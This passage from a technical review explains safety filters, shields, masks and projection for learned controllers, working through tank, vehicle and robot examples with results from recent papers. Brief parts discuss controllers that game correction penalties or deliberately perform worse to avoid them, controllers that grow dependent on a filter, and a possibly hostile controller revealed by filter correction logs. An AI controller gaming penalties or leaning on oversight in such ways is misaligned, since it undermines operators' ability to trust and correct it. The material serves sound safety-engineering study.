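The result is the largest robustly invariant set. No round removes a state from any such set, because each of its states has a command that keeps the plant inside the set. The result can be empty. Suppose the tank's pump wears until it delivers at most 7 litres per second. Each round then removes about a centimetre from the bottom of the band, and the 198th round removes what is left. The empty result is correct, because if demand stayed at 8 litres per second, even a full tank would drop below the band after about 33 minutes.

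Computers do this by dividing the states into a grid of cells and treating a cell as reachable if the plant might reach it from any point in the current one. This makes the method err on the strict side. Krasowski and colleagues require this of every safety check, which may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. With cells 10 centimetres high, the tank's top cell runs from 2.9 to 3.0 metres. The inflow limit is 4 throughout that cell, although 14 would be safe at the bottom. With smaller cells, the method rejects fewer safe commands.

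They also take more computation, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. One tank needs 200 one-centimetre cells, while ten connected tanks need 200¹⁰, or about 10²³.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid some of this computation and memory use for plants in which some states are safer than others in a consistent order. In car following, a longer gap, a lower speed and a faster car in front are all safer, and a vehicle that starts in a safer state than another stays in a safer state if both receive the same commands and disturbances. The program can then store a single threshold, such as the smallest safe gap, for each combination of the other quantities. With 1,000 divisions for each of three quantities, it stores a million numbers instead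 of a billion cells. It finds each threshold by repeatedly halving the search range, and a graphics card can work on all the thresholds in parallel.

The table compares some of their timings on one high-end consumer graphics card with those of an improved version of an earlier method that tracks only the boundary of the set.

| Plant | Quantities in the state | Cells | Boundary tracking | Thresholds |
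|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3 | 10⁹ | 126 s | 0.017 s |
| Car following | 5 | 10⁹ | 410 s | 0.14 s |
| Car following | 5 | 10¹¹ | did not finish | 4.9 s |
| Turning ahead of an oncoming car | 3 | 10¹⁴ | did not finish | 70 s |

Few plants have an order like this. Even the tank doesn't, because its level can be too high or too low. If a safe set is computed for each limit separately, a state can be in both sets and still be unsafe. In the 3-centimetre band, switching the pump off always keeps the level below the upper limit and running it at full rate always keeps it above the lower one, but no inflow does both.

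Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their demonstration, a simulated left turn in which a car waits for one oncoming vehicle and then turns ahead of another. They check the car's state against both sets but don't claim that the combination is invariant. Their program recomputed the sets whenever the measured speed of the oncoming traffic changed enough, taking an average of 62 milliseconds for one and 77 for the other, each on a grid of 10¹⁰ cells. The controller could still leave the sets at a penalty, so the demonstration shows how quickly the sets can be computed but doesn't guarantee safety.

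A related computation from *reachability analysis* gives each state a number instead of a verdict. Let the function harm(x) be positive when state x is harmful and zero or negative otherwise. The value of a state is the lowest peak of harm(x) that any policy can achieve from there on, and the safe states are those with a value of zero or less. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a version that also rates each command:

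Q(x, u) = max{harm(x), lowest Q(x′, u′) over all next commands u′}.

This version of the formula leaves out disturbances; including them means using the worst next state in place of x′. Computing Q on a grid takes as much computation as before. A humanoid robot with 29 joints would need 10²⁹ cells with only ten positions per joint, before counting speeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate Q for such a robot. In a simulated task of walking while keeping clear of a protected region, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent with the filter and kept 97 percent of its unfiltered performance. They call the result a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, so it belongs with methods that rely on testing.

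### Barrier conditions

Instead of computing the safe set on a grid, an engineer can propose one as a formula. A *barrier function* b(x) is zero or positive inside the proposed set and negative outside it. The discrete-time barrier condition permits a command u only if

b(f(x, u, d)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x) for every d within the bound,

where γ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designer chooses. If the condition holds at every step, then after k steps b is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never turns negative. Setting γ = 1 only requires the next state to be in the set. Smaller values also limit how much of the remaining margin one step can use up.

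For the tank's upper limit, take b = 3.0 − h. The condition becomes

u ≤ 4 + 100γ(3.0 − h).

With γ = 1 this is the exact limit from before. With γ = 0.5 the limit at 2.9 metres is 9 litres per second, the same as with a setpoint of 2.96 metres. The two match at every level, and so do the lower limits. The range of setpoints in the previous section was therefore a barrier condition with γ = 0.5, enforced by an ordinary feedback loop.

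The check takes little computation, and the amount depends mainly on the number of command variables, since the check needs no grid. Zhang and colleagues note that with a continuous-time model in which commands enter linearly, finding the nearest acceptable command is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The condition can be harder to solve in discrete time. For the vehicle, it contains the square of the new speed, and therefore the square of the command.

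Most of the difficulty is in finding b. The designer has to prove that every state in the proposed set has a command that satisfies the condition, which amounts to proving that the set is robustly invariant. An obvious choice of b, such as the gap itself, can fail this test. With γ = 1 and the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with 9 metres to go, the condition permits full braking, which leaves 4.6 metres, and then permits it again, which leaves 1.5 metres. At the third step no command satisfies it. Using g − v²/10 as the barrier function would have prevented the vehicle from reaching 10 m/s with only 9 metres to go.

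If the barrier function is valid, the controller can be left with no permitted command only when the state is outside the set. b is negative there, and the condition requires the plant to recover part of the shortfall at each step. If the tank stands at 3.1 metres and γ = 0.4, the only permitted command is to switch the pump off. With γ = 0.5, the level would have to fall by 5 centimetres, but at the lowest demand it falls by only 4 even with the pump off, so no command qualifies. Designers often allow violations of the condition but penalise them heavily, so that the program picks the command that violates it least.

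### Keeping a stopping plan in reserve

A *predictive filter* checks one proposed command at a time by looking for a safe way to continue, without computing the safe set. The designer supplies the plant model, the disturbance bound and a *terminal set*, a small robustly invariant set that is easy to verify. For a vehicle facing a fixed obstacle, the terminal set can be the states in which the vehicle has stopped before reaching the obstacle.

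When the controller proposes a command, the filter searches for a sequence of further commands that leads into the terminal set. In the test Krasowski and colleagues describe, the filter over-approximates the states the plant could reach along the way and requires that all of them are harmless and the final ones lie in the terminal set. If the filter finds a sequence that passes, it executes the proposed command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

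Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 16 metres from the obstacle, and the controller proposes to hold that speed for half a second. This would leave 11 metres, and the vehicle can stop in 10, so the filter accepts the command and stores the plan "brake fully for two seconds". At the next step the controller again proposes to hold its speed. This would leave only 6 metres, which is too short for any plan to stop the vehicle, so the filter begins the stored plan instead. If the controller keeps making the same proposal, the vehicle stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

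If the filter starts with a verified plan, it always has a safe command available. The filter verified the stored plan for every disturbance within the bound, so the rest of the plan is still valid after each step. When the plan ends, the plant is in the terminal set and can stay there.

This approach suits plants with many state variables because its optimisation problem has only one unknown for each command variable at each step of the plan. The filter has to solve this problem while the plant is running. If the solver runs out of time, the filter treats the proposal as unsafe and falls back on its stored plan. The filter will also reject safe commands if its plan is too short. At 10 m/s, it needs to look ahead at least five half-second steps, one for the proposal and four for braking.

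Disturbances make long plans harder to verify. With a fixed sequence of inflows, the uncertainty in the tank's level grows by 4 centimetres at each step and fills the whole band after 50 steps. A plan that reacts to measurements avoids this. For example, the tank's reserve plan could be to run the setpoint rule at 2.0 metres.

### Shields as solved games

A shield uses a finite model in which the controller and its environment take turns. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of the next states that the model allows, and the controller wins if the safety rule holds forever. For a rule that forbids certain states, solving this game is the same as fixed-point iteration. The output is a table that lists, for each state, every action after which the controller can still win whatever the environment does.

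Games can also handle rules about sequences of events, such as "if the robot slips for several steps in a row, stop". Whether an action is safe then depends on the past, so the program adds the relevant history to the state. For limits on motion, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) prove in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a shield enforcing a limit on the k-th derivative of position has to store k positions, including the current one. The first derivative is speed, the second is acceleration and the third is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

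On a road with 100 positions, there are 10,000 two-position histories for an acceleration limit and a million three-position histories for a jerk limit. The standard construction stores one more position in each history, so it needs a hundred times as many. Cano and colleagues save further work by solving the speed limit first and discarding every history that breaks it before moving on to acceleration and jerk.

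In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez build a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes its commands from a language model. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. In the worst case, the time needed to compute a shield from such rules grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rules and exponentially with the number of bits that describe actions and surroundings. Their robot has 17 bits for actions and 20 for surroundings, which makes about 10¹¹ combinations at each step.

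Their program was still able to compute the shield before the robot started. While the robot ran, the shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control cycle. In 480 simulated scenarios with a person giving the instructions, the robot broke its rules 495 times without the shield and never with it. The same rules defined violations and generated the shield, so the result shows that the software works as designed but is little evidence of whether those rules would keep a real robot upright.

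Designers keep such games small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method scales because it computes the shield on only the safety-relevant part of the model. Rodríguez and Sánchez give a similar reason for not computing the whole controller this way. A finite model that captured terrain, contact forces and task goals would be too large to solve, and a drastically simplified one would not represent the robot accurately.

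If the environment can force a violation from the starting state, no shield exists, and the designer finds this out before anything runs. The designer can then relax the rules or assume limits on what the environment can do. Rodríguez and Sánchez, for instance, assume that the slope under the robot changes by at most two levels per step.

### Shields with a risk threshold

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A robot on a slippery floor may slide towards a drop whatever it does, and a shield that forbids every risk would leave it nothing to do. Probabilistic shields use a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action a in state s as

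risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

summed over all possible next states s′, where r(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from s′. The designer supplies the model, the safety rule and a threshold, say 0.01, and the shield permits every action whose risk stays within the threshold. When no action does, it permits those with the lowest risk.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that has a 1 percent chance of harm and otherwise brings it back to a completely safe place. A shield that allows a 1 percent risk per action permits the trip every time, but after 100 trips the probability of harm is 63 percent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common variant, which compares each action with the safest one available, doesn't guarantee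 a limit on the total risk either.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can solve the problem completely. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, and each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. The designer accepts a total risk of 50 percent. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets this limit exactly, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. When the robot proposes the harmful action in room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room B. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, it breaks the limit, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues construct such a case for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

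A shield can still guarantee the limit if it also blocks some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues start from a shield that permits only the safest actions, then add choices from a log of past behaviour one at a time. They accept each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

One test of the new shield used a model in which a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out. A controller that ignored safety had a 48 percent probability of harm, well above the limit of 5 percent. A shield that used a fixed margin per action permitted every action, so the risk stayed at 48 percent. A shield that forbade all avoidable risk permitted 77 percent of the controller's actions, while the new shield permitted 85 percent with a total risk of 5 percent.

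The largest model in these tests, a drone delivery task, had about 87,000 states. Computing the lowest achievable risks took less than a second, and even the slowest of the new shields answered about 900 queries per second. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists as a limitation that its tool can only handle small state spaces, because it has to enumerate every state. The grids of Sonmez and colleagues are much larger, but their method depends on a special structure that most models lack.

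All these figures are correct only if the probabilities are right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with uncertain probabilities and calls a shield realisable only if the controller can always keep complying with it.

### When no permitted command exists

If the calculated safe set is empty, the plant can't meet its specification, and the designer has to change one or the other. A stronger pump or a wider band would fix this for the tank. For a vehicle on a public road, the safe set is empty if every collision counts as harm and other drivers may do anything, because they could run into the vehicle even when it is parked. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable harm caused by others.

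The induction proof guarantees that a plant always has a permitted command if it starts in a robustly invariant set and behaves as its model predicts. A running plant can have no permitted command if it started outside the set, if something pushed it out, or if the interface was checking a set that was never invariant, as with the vehicle's gap. Conflicts between hand-written rules can also cause this, as Luo and colleagues found with their cooling plants.

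The interface still has to send a command to the actuators. Switching the pump off is clearly best when the tank is at 3.1 metres, and full braking is best when the vehicle is 9 metres from the obstacle, though it can't prevent the collision. An interface that reported an error and repeated the last command might do far more damage.

Values from reachability analysis help here because they rank bad outcomes, which a list of safe states does not. When the filter of Zhang and colleagues finds no acceptable action, it picks the safest one available, without switching to a separate emergency controller. They tested it by pushing the humanoid while it stood near a region representing a person. The robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the region after a light push, but after a strong one it gave up its balance and fell away from the region.

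## Masking, rescaling, projection and replacement compared

Once an interface has worked out the permitted commands, it can either offer the controller only those commands or accept any proposed command and correct the unsafe ones, as safety filters do. The two arrangements are equally safe if they use the same plant model and permitted set. But the choice between them may greatly affect how well the controller learns and how much operators find out about the controller.

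### Four responses to an unsafe request

At 2.95 metres the tank can take 0 to 9 litres per second. Suppose the controller wants 15.

- *Masking* removes the other commands before the controller chooses, so it cannot request 15 at all. If the pump had five settings, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the mask would leave 0 and 5.
- *Rescaling* shrinks the controller's full range to fit the permitted one. A request for 15 is three quarters of the way from 0 to 20, so the pump delivers three quarters of 9, which is 6.75.
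- *Projection* sends the nearest permitted command, 9.
- *Replacement* discards the request and sends the fallback controller's command. A fallback that delivers 4 litres per second in the upper half of the tank and 8 in the lower half is safe at every level, so here the pump delivers 4.

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into masking, projection and replacement, and treat rescaling as the form that masking takes when commands vary continuously.

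In every case the pump receives a permitted inflow, which is all the proof of the guarantee requires. A controller that always picks from the list would behave identically behind a projection or replacement filter, because these filters pass permitted commands unchanged. A controller and its filter together act as a controller that issues only permitted commands. Choosing from the list and filtering commands therefore prevent the same harms, and if the plant model is wrong, both rely on the same wrong set.

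They can still produce different behaviour. Suppose demand is steady at 6 litres per second and the controller requests 20 at every step. With projection or rescaling, the level settles at 2.98 metres and the pump runs at a constant 6. With replacement, the pump delivers 20 for one step, which raises the level from 2.84 to 2.98 metres, and then 4 for the next seven steps, until the level is back at 2.84 and the filter accepts 20 again. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*. It is safe as defined here, but it wears out pumps.

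### The formulas

Let U be the full range of commands and P(x) the permitted set in state x. Projection solves

executed command = the v in P(x) that minimises ‖v − u‖,

where u is the request and ‖v − u‖ is the distance between the two commands. Replacement returns u if it lies in P(x) and the fallback command otherwise. When there is one command variable, with full range u_min to u_max and permitted range p_min to p_max, rescaling gives

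executed command = p_min + (u − u_min)(p_max − p_min)/(u_max − u_min).

With several variables, this version of rescaling treats the permitted set as a box, though the set may have a different shape. Suppose two pumps feed the tank and their total may not exceed 9. The largest square box that fits allows each pump at most 4.5, which rules out running one pump at 9 while the other is off. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) developed masks for other convex shapes, meaning shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points.

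Their *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the permitted set through the request and shortens the distance in proportion:

executed command = c + (λ_P/λ_U)(u − c).

Here λ_P is the distance along that line from c to the edge of the permitted set, and λ_U is the distance along it from c to the edge of the full range. In the tank, c is 4.5, λ_P is 4.5 and λ_U is 15.5, so a request for 15 becomes 4.5 + (4.5/15.5) × 10.5, or about 7.55.

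The *generator mask* has the controller choose a list z of numbers between −1 and 1, and computes

executed command = c + Gz.

The columns of the matrix G, called generators, describe the permitted set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat faces. For one pump, G is 4.5, half the width of the permitted range. A request for 15 out of 20 means z = 0.5 and gives 6.75, the same as simple rescaling. The ray mask gives a different answer because the permitted range is centred at 4.5 and the full range at 10. The two masks would agree if the centres were the same.

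A third design, the *distributional mask*, works for controllers that choose commands at random according to probabilities. It sets the probability of every unpermitted command to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a controller gives the pump's five settings probabilities of 5, 15, 20, 40 and 20 percent, and only the first two settings, 0 and 5, are permitted. With the mask, it chooses 0 a quarter of the time and 5 three quarters of the time. This is easy with a list of commands, but sampling from a continuous range takes much longer. Stolz and colleagues estimated that the distributional mask would slow training about 170-fold on a task with six command variables, compared with 1.6-fold for the generator mask and 2.7-fold for the ray mask.

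The table follows the request for 15 one step further, with demand at its lowest. The last column shows how much the executed inflow changes per extra litre requested, for a small increase in the request.

| Method | Inflow | Next level | Permitted at the next step | Change per extra litre requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 9 | 3.000 m | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 7.55 | 2.985 m | 0 to 5.45 | 0.29 |
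| Generator mask | 6.75 | 2.978 m | 0 to 6.25 | 0.45 |
| Replacement | 4 | 2.950 m | 0 to 9 | 0 |

Projection replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, which lies on the edge of the permitted set and so leaves no margin. Krasowski and colleagues observed the effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the controller with a very small permitted set.

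### What the controller and its operators can find out

A mask over a list gives the controller its limits before it chooses, but a filter can change a command without reporting the change. If the controller predicts the level from its request of 15 when the pump is running at 9, the prediction will be wrong, so a designer should return the executed command along with the next measurement. With rescaling, the effect of a request depends on the state. A request for 15 delivers 15 litres per second at 2.8 metres, 6.75 at 2.95 and 3 at 3.0. The controller can learn this relationship, or the interface can report the current range. Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing whether such information helps learning.

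Rescaling also changes requests that were already safe. A controller trained without it may ask for 6 litres per second at 2.95 metres to match demand, but rescaling would reduce that to 2.7. Projection and replacement are therefore better choices for restricting an existing controller without retraining it, because they leave safe requests unchanged.

Filters have the advantage that each correction gives the people in charge evidence about the controller. A controller that requests 20 at 2.95 metres, day after day, may be badly trained or hostile, and they will be able to see the pattern in the log of corrections before anyone relies on its judgement elsewhere. With a list mask, the same controller leaves no such record. To compare the methods, Krasowski and colleagues had to use a substitute measure for masks, the average size of the permitted set during a run relative to its size at the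 plant's resting point. That number reflects where the plant has been and is little guide to what the controller would have done without the mask.

### When the optimiser fails

Replacement needs very little computation because it only checks whether one proposed command is safe and, if it isn't, substitutes a safe command held in reserve. A list mask has to check every command on the list. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, and the solver may find no answer.

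In theory an answer always exists inside the safe set, but Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors often made the problem unsolvable in practice. When the vehicle from the previous section is travelling at 10 m/s and is exactly 10 metres from the obstacle, full braking is the only permitted command. If rounding turns 10 metres into 9.9999, no command qualifies. Projection makes such failures more likely because it moves the plant to the edge of the safe set whenever the controller pushes against the limit. Krasowski and colleagues propose aiming slightly inside the permitted set. Based on their experience, they advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter to build on.

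Masks have the same problem. The ray mask needs the distance to the edge of the permitted set, and finding this for a zonotope requires a separate optimisation. If the set can't be computed, the mask can't supply any commands. Projection filters and masks therefore also need a fallback command, and in that sense every complete design includes replacement.

Zhang and colleagues replace the solver with a neural network trained to output the correction. Training penalises the squared size of the correction and any predicted harm above the limit, with the weight on the harm penalty increasing over time. The network always returns a command, even where projection has no solution, but nothing guarantees that the command is permitted.

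### Effects on policy gradients

Many learned controllers choose commands at random from a distribution π(u|x), and training adjusts the distribution. A *policy-gradient* method changes the network's weights in the direction

average of [gradient of log π(u|x)] × A(x, u),

where the advantage A(x, u) measures how much better command u turned out than the controller's average choice in state x. Commands that turn out better than average become more likely.

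A projection filter changes requests for 10, 15 and 20 at 2.95 metres to 9. All three then have the same consequences, which give the controller no basis for choosing between them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. With two pumps and a limit of 9 on their total, requests for (7, 4), (8, 5) and (9, 6) all become (6, 3). In general, requests outside the limit become the same command if they lie on the same line at right angles to the boundary, however far from it they are.

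The effect depends on where the designer places the filter in the learning algorithm. If the designer treats it as part of the environment, the algorithm stays the same and learns by comparing the results of different requests. If a tank controller draws its requests from a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 2, only about one request in 740 is below 9. Nearly all its experience in that state is therefore identical, and it learns very slowly.

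The training algorithm can also treat the filter as part of the policy and differentiate through it. The gradient then loses its component perpendicular to the boundary. With one pump, this removes the whole gradient. With two, the controller can still learn to shift water from one pump to the other, but it gets no signal that the total it commands is too high.

Replacing the requested command with a fixed fallback removes the gradient in every direction, because the executed command no longer depends on the request. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that the controller then gets little guidance on how to avoid the next intervention. The last-moment switch to the fallback also makes the plant's response change abruptly, which adds noise to the estimates the controller learns from.

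Their remedy is to blend the two commands,

executed command = (1 − λ) × request + λ × fallback command,

with a weight λ that grows from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. The blend also reduces the controller's random variation, multiplying its variance by (1 − λ)². The gradient survives as long as λ is below 1. In the tank, with a request of 15 and a fallback of 4, λ has to be at least 6/11 to bring the inflow down to 9. A smaller weight would give a smooth gradient and an unsafe command. Cao and colleagues choose λ from an approximate limit on the probability of an unsafe command and keep hard checks as a separate trigger, so the smooth part alone doesn't provide a guarantee for every controller.

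Rescaling keeps the gradient because different requests lead to different commands. Stolz and colleagues prove that the policy gradient for the ray mask has the same form as without a mask, so a standard algorithm works whether the mask is treated as part of the policy or the environment. The same is true of the generator mask if the matrix G is invertible. Otherwise the algorithm needs a corrected formula.

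A simpler way to restore the signal is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction. In principle this does not change which behaviour is best, because the controller can avoid the penalty by requesting the command that the filter would have sent. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty improved both projection and replacement. They warn that in other tasks the controller might learn to exploit the penalty, or perform the task worse in order to avoid it.

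### Two benchmarks that disagree

Krasowski and colleagues made the first broad comparison. They trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor drone steady in a vertical plane, using five learning set-ups with ten random starts each. The three methods used the same safe set and never violated it, whereas the unrestricted controllers kept violating it even after training had settled. Averaged over the five set-ups on the quadrotor task, replacement earned the highest reward and intervened least. The replacement commands were drawn at random from the permitted set, so each correction also tried a new command.

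Two years later, Stolz and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the earlier one, reached a different result. They compared masks with random replacement on four simulated tasks, with ten random starts each. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks involve steadying a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged figure learns to walk under a limit on total motor power, which is not a safety rule. Higher scores are better.

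| Task | Permitted share of commands | No restriction | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

The masks clearly performed best on Seeker and Walker2D but roughly tied with replacement on the quadrotors, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. In the earlier study, masking had to represent the permitted set as a box with the same centre as the full range. The quadrotor's two commands depend on each other, and Stolz and colleagues found that in their version of the task a box often could not represent the permitted set at all. The earlier mask probably did worse than replacement because its box excluded safe commands that a better-shaped mask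 would allow.

The choice of algorithm may also matter. The later study used only PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that assumes its training data come from the current policy, and random replacements break this assumption. The earlier study averaged over several algorithms, some of which can learn from commands the current policy did not choose.

Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks beat replacement when the permitted set isn't too small a share of the full range. That fits the first three tasks but not Walker2D, where the share was smallest and masks outperformed replacement by the widest margin. Walking requires coordinated movements, and if more than 90% of commands aren't permitted, replacement early on turns most of a stride into random motion. That may explain the masks' lead on Walker2D better than the size of the permitted set does. Neither study justifies a general ranking, because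 both used small simulated tasks, the results on Walker2D varied by about half their average from run to run, and the later study didn't test projection.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robot policies now learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error. *Diffusion* and *flow-matching* policies start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements. The demonstrations are usually recorded without a safety filter, so a filter's correction can put the robot in a position unlike any in the demonstrations, and the policy's next movements may be useless.

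*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a filter, PACS, that changes the robot's speed but not its path. PACS turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory. Like a predictive filter, it keeps a verified stopping plan in reserve, and this plan always brakes along that trajectory. It checks a thousand times a second that the latest plan would not endanger a person, wherever the person might move within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. PACS is a form of replacement in which the fallback follows the policy's planned path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its input does not depend on how fast the robot is moving.

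In simulation, a ball moved across the table while the robot lifted or placed objects. Under a rule against any contact while moving, the robot completed 69 percent of its tasks with PACS and 4 percent with a barrier-function filter, which steered it away from the ball. Without a filter, the same set-up completed 70 percent. The original, unfiltered controller completed 91 percent, so most of the loss came from converting its commands into joint movements, not from braking. A version of PACS that treated each action separately, instead of planning from the whole action chunk, completed only 41 percent.

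The researchers then had a real arm sort blocks next to a person, take blocks from a person's hand, and bring a fork to a printed face. With 30 trials per task and policy, the average success rate was 80 percent with the PACS filter and 79 percent without it. Without the filter, the robot spent 56 percent of the time in an unsafe state, where a forbidden collision was possible in the worst case but did not necessarily happen. In the sorting task, the robot completed 80 percent of trials with PACS and 43 percent with the barrier-function filter.

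Braking works because people move out of the way. A box left on the planned path would block the robot until someone moved it or the policy changed its plan, and Römer and colleagues leave such stationary obstacles to future work. A filter that steers around obstacles handles stationary ones better, provided the policy can recover from the detour.

*X-Safe* (2026) applies a ray mask to robot arms. The rays start at the arm's current position, so a request to move never turns into a complete stop. It rejects projection because that would place all unsafe requests on the boundary of the permitted set, and the arm would spend much of its time almost touching things. With high probability, its permitted sets contain few collisions, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that they contain none.

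Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, put the restriction inside the policy and keep it there during both training and use. A flow-matching policy builds its action chunk in N steps. Let x be the unfinished chunk and d the next step. The permitted chunks satisfy a list of linear limits, aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ. ActSafeGuard computes how far the step can go before it meets the first limit,

α = the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ · x)/(aᵢ · d), over all limits that the step approaches,

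and then moves by d if α is at least 1 and by αd otherwise. If the initial random numbers satisfy the limits, every later version of the chunk does too.

In the two-pump example, with the total limited to 9, a step of (6, 3) from (3, 3) would lead to (9, 6). The step would add 9 to the total, but there is room for only 3, so α is 3/9 and the step ends at (5, 4). Projecting (9, 6) would instead give (6, 3). Unlike the ray mask, this rescaling leaves permitted steps unchanged. If the policy in this example asks for one more litre from the first pump, the result shifts by about 0.1 litres from the second pump to the first. Training can therefore move the result along the boundary, but the gradient gives no information about the length of a step that was already too long.

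The team tested two large pretrained policies on four simulated two-armed tasks, such as hanging up a mug. π0.5 takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, and Fast-WAM was also trained to predict how the scene changes. The table shows average success rates in percent, first with limits on joint positions and then with speed limits added.

| Method | π0.5, position | π0.5, position and speed | Fast-WAM, position | Fast-WAM, position and speed |
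|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 75.25 | 75.25 | 83.25 | 83.25 |
| Projection | 74.75 | 76.25 | 76.25 | 75.50 |
| Truncation | 77.25 | 76.75 | 79.50 | 81.75 |
| GaugeFlow | 75.00 | – | 77.25 | – |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25 | 81.50 | 82.00 | 83.00 |

Truncation clips each chunk of actions after the policy has generated it. GaugeFlow trains the policy in coordinates that turn the permitted set into a ball, which works only when the set doesn't change with the robot's state. All the restricted versions stayed within the limits at every step. Without restrictions, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in 51 percent of steps and Fast-WAM in 23 percent, although all the demonstrations used to train them were within those limits.

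Those limits were mostly the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so a violation meant an unusual movement, not necessarily a dangerous one. A robot could obey them all and still hit somebody. The comparison is also uneven, because projection and truncation acted only after training, whereas ActSafeGuard was part of training. Its lead may therefore come more from training than from the formula. The researchers' own test suggests the same. When they kept the restriction but blocked the gradient through the scaling factor, success at placing a shoe fell from 98 to 3 percent. Success at placing a cup, with position limits alone, fell only from 97 to 95 percent. The range that speed limits allow shifts as the robot moves, and learning to work within it seems to be much harder than learning a fixed range.

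### Training with the filter, and coming to depend on it

A controller trained behind a filter can in theory perform as well as any safe controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for a perfect filter, one that passes every command that keeps the plant in the safe set and changes any other command to one that does. A safe policy proposes only commands that this filter passes, so the filter prevents unsafe behaviour without ruling out any safe behaviour. The best performance possible with the filter is therefore the best that any safe controller can achieve. A controller trained to within some margin of the best filtered performance is within the same margin of the best safe performance, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

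The theorem covers where learning can end up, not how long it takes, so it doesn't contradict the problems with gradients. A filter that rejects some safe commands can exclude the best behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to justify training their humanoid on the task reward alone, without a safety penalty, and add that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

Training with the filter also prepares the controller for the filter's corrections in use. A filter that minimises each correction looks only one step ahead, and the nearest safe command may be a poor one for the task. A controller trained with the filter can learn to plan around this. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested this with predictive filters, which corrected the controller's commands during training and ensured that each practice run began in a safe state. The controllers learned from less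 data, performed better in the end and chattered less, and training no longer caused violations.

A controller trained behind a filter may also become dependent on it. Suppose the tank controller earns a reward for keeping the level high. Requesting 20 at every step is an excellent policy behind a projection filter, because it holds the tank at 2.98 metres when demand is 6. Without the filter, the next step would take the level to 3.12 metres. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) argues that filters in general stop the controller from learning to avoid unsafe actions, because they override those actions.

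*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in robots that compete with one another, whose controllers learn to cooperate with the filter and avoid needless overrides. Both findings can be right, because the tendency depends on how an override affects the controller's objective. The controller has good reason to avoid overrides if they interrupt a manoeuvre and the robot loses ground to its opponent, but not if the filter sends exactly the command that suits its objective, as projection does for the greedy tank controller.

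The controller's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works, and the theorem assumes that the filter will stay in place. The dependence matters when operators bypass the filter for maintenance, move the controller to another plant or change the limits. It also leads the controller to hold the plant at the edge of the calculated safe set, where there is no margin for error in the plant model.

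A penalty for corrections discourages this, but the size of a correction is a poor measure of the danger it averted. Cutting an inflow from 15 to 9 is the same correction whether the larger inflow would have wet the floor or flooded the building. *Learn With Imagination* therefore keeps the filter during training and estimates the violations that would have occurred without it. The controller has to keep these estimated violations within a limit while it pursues its reward, so it can learn from violations that the filter prevented.

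## Language models as controllers behind a restricted interface

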